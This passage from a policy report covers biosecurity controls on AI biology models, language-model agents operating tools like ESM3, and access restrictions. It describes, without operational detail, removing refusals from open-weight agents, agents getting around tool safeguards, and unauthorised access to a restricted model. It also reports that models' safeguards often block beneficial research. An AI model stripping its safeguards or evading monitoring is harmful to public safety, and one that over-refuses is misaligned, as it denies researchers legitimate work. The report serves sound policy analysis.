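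Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, and that nobody can withdraw hazardous data once it is published. Euronews (2026) reports that no universal framework currently governs such data, and developers who exclude it do so voluntarily. Controls on new data would not restrict the many viral sequences that are already public.

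A scientist at the University of Virginia tested the idea against the COVID-19 pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, teams around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Vaccine makers used such data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposed system might have placed much of this work in its upper levels.

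Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions during an outbreak. But an expert panel would have had to do so in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. The Virginia scientist supports the framework but asks for a faster exception. Automatically exempting every newly discovered virus would be fast, but the data would stay public even if the virus later proved to be a good starting point for a weapon.

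### What protects people from a bad forecast?

In weather forecasting, the main outside protection is the public warning service. In most countries, a national weather service compares several models with observations, and its forecasters decide whether to warn the public. They can catch a fault in one AI model before it affects a warning, and they know from decades of forecast verification where models tend to fail. Weather developers therefore have a better justification than most developers for having no misuse evaluation.

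A weather service's comparison of several models doesn't protect an energy company that runs Aurora itself and acts on the result. Manipulated data could also distort the forecasts of every model the service compares.

Time-series models have no institution equivalent to a weather warning service. A hospital that uses Chronos-2 to plan its beds may have nobody else to check the forecast, so a model card that lists the model's weaknesses is more valuable there than in a field with professional forecasters. For a small organisation using a downloaded forecasting model, the card may be the only protection available.

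### What changes when an agent runs the tool?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) explains why agents, language models that operate other software, weaken a protection that biology developers never had to build: many biological tools are hard to use. A person has to know which tool suits the task, prepare the input, type commands, write small programs to connect tools, and interpret the output. An agent can help with each step or do it alone, so someone could benefit from a tool without understanding it.

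The Forum distinguishes this from the danger that experts might use agents to search more designs and combine more tools than they could by hand.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven language models as agents. Many scored about 80 per cent when asked which tool would perform a given function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a research project and left them to work out what the project needed.

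Lee and colleagues then had the agents perform simple tasks with the protein model ESM3 and a tool that predicts how viruses evade immunity. The agents could run both, but most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The tasks covered only the first steps of using a tool, far short of a complete design project, so the results show only that the expertise barrier is lower.

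The same experiment shows how a language model's safeguards can cover a tool that has none. Closed-weight language models often declined the tasks, or a content filter blocked them, especially when the tasks involved viral proteins. ESM3 cannot refuse a request, but anyone who asks an agent to run it must describe the task in words, and the language model can assess that description before any sequence reaches ESM3.

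The company that runs the agent can also inspect the program the agent writes, check the sequence the tool returns, and keep a record of the whole project. The Forum says monitoring has to cover all these steps together, because each one may look harmless on its own. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorisation and human review.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind shows how this might work in practice. NTI reports that a plugin connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI approves researchers before they can use those tools through GPT-Rosalind, even if a tool's developer doesn't screen users.

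This protection covers only people who use the agent. A trained biologist can still download the small version of ESM3 and run it directly. But only people who can't run the tool themselves gain a new ability from an agent, so the agent is a sensible place for the safeguard.

A language-model agent's safeguards cannot prevent misuse of a biological tool if the agent has open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals and run it without a content filter. No company keeps a record of the use or can suspend the user's account. If the biological tool can also be downloaded, nobody can block its use. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biological tasks, stresses that developers cannot take back open weights. It suggests that some of the agent skills it tested should be available only to accredited researchers. The argument for restricted release then applies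 to general language models as well as to biology models.

Safeguards built into each biological tool are unlikely to be enough, since the Forum reports experimental evidence that agents may get around them. Chan and colleagues likewise want protections for the whole system of agent, software, databases and laboratory equipment, as well as for the underlying model.

Agents also make misuse evaluations go out of date sooner. When EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, few people could have asked an agent to operate it. A beginner with an agent can now do more with the same downloaded weights. Evaluators would need to repeat a reassuring 2024 test with current agents, and the Forum wants them to test agents and tools together.

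### How much risk does a tool add?

People who favour openness tend to believe that a biology model adds little to what a determined person could already do. NTI's scan of the field partly supports them, reporting that biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that media reports, often featuring think-tank and company leaders, helped make the danger a government priority, which is a reason to ask for measurements of it.

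The measurements so far come mostly from language models, and the results are mixed. NTI describes a randomised trial in which access to language models gave beginners no statistically significant advantage at hands-on laboratory work as of mid-2025. In a separate study, people with access completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The advantage was large in computer-based biology, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could match or exceed experts with a language model's help.

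These results suggest that laboratory skill is now a bigger barrier than knowledge of software. Newer models may have weakened that barrier as well. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their latest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not give expert-level help with novel catastrophic weapons. A trial in which beginners used an agent with and without a biology model such as Evo 2 would measure the biology model's contribution more directly.

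### Do restrictions hold?

AlphaFold 3 is a discouraging example for supporters of restriction. Google DeepMind soon gave academics the weights, and other teams built alternatives, including OpenFold3 (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*) and Boltz-2, which NTI says is widely used. Restricting a model that other laboratories can reproduce mainly delays access to its capabilities. The delay can still be worthwhile if suppliers use it to improve DNA screening.

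Access restrictions can also fail. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, though Anthropic had limited it to selected partners. If one of the best-funded AI companies struggles to keep unauthorised users out, a university laboratory is unlikely to do better.

Models that depend on private data are harder to copy. Isomorphic Labs attributes much of its drug-design engine's performance to data and methods it has not published, and outsiders can't rebuild the engine from a research paper. This favours controls on data over controls on weights, at least for data that are expensive to produce. But NTI warns that outsiders also know less about what such private systems can do, which makes oversight harder.

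### What do restrictions cost legitimate research?

Researchers who spoke to NTI said that language models' safeguards often block beneficial work with biological tools. Part of the problem is that most policies, according to *BioTIER*, treat a model as either public or private and offer little guidance on giving verified researchers more access.

Verification also creates problems. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello that it involves legal fees, hosting bills and staff time. Many journals and funders require open data and tools, so a developer who restricts a model may have trouble publishing it. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, which would hurt some of the laboratories that openness is supposed to help. One interviewee said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that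 their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

Some of these drawbacks depend on how strict the system is. Steph Guerra of RAND wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access for the datasets most open to misuse (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Legitimate scientists could then have more data than they do now, if governments pay for the projects as well as the restrictions.

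These accounts come from interviews and individual cases, so they do not show how many projects restrictions delay or prevent. Developers who already review applications could help measure this. Biohub, for example, could publish how many blocked researchers apply for access, how long they wait, how many it turns down and where they work, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
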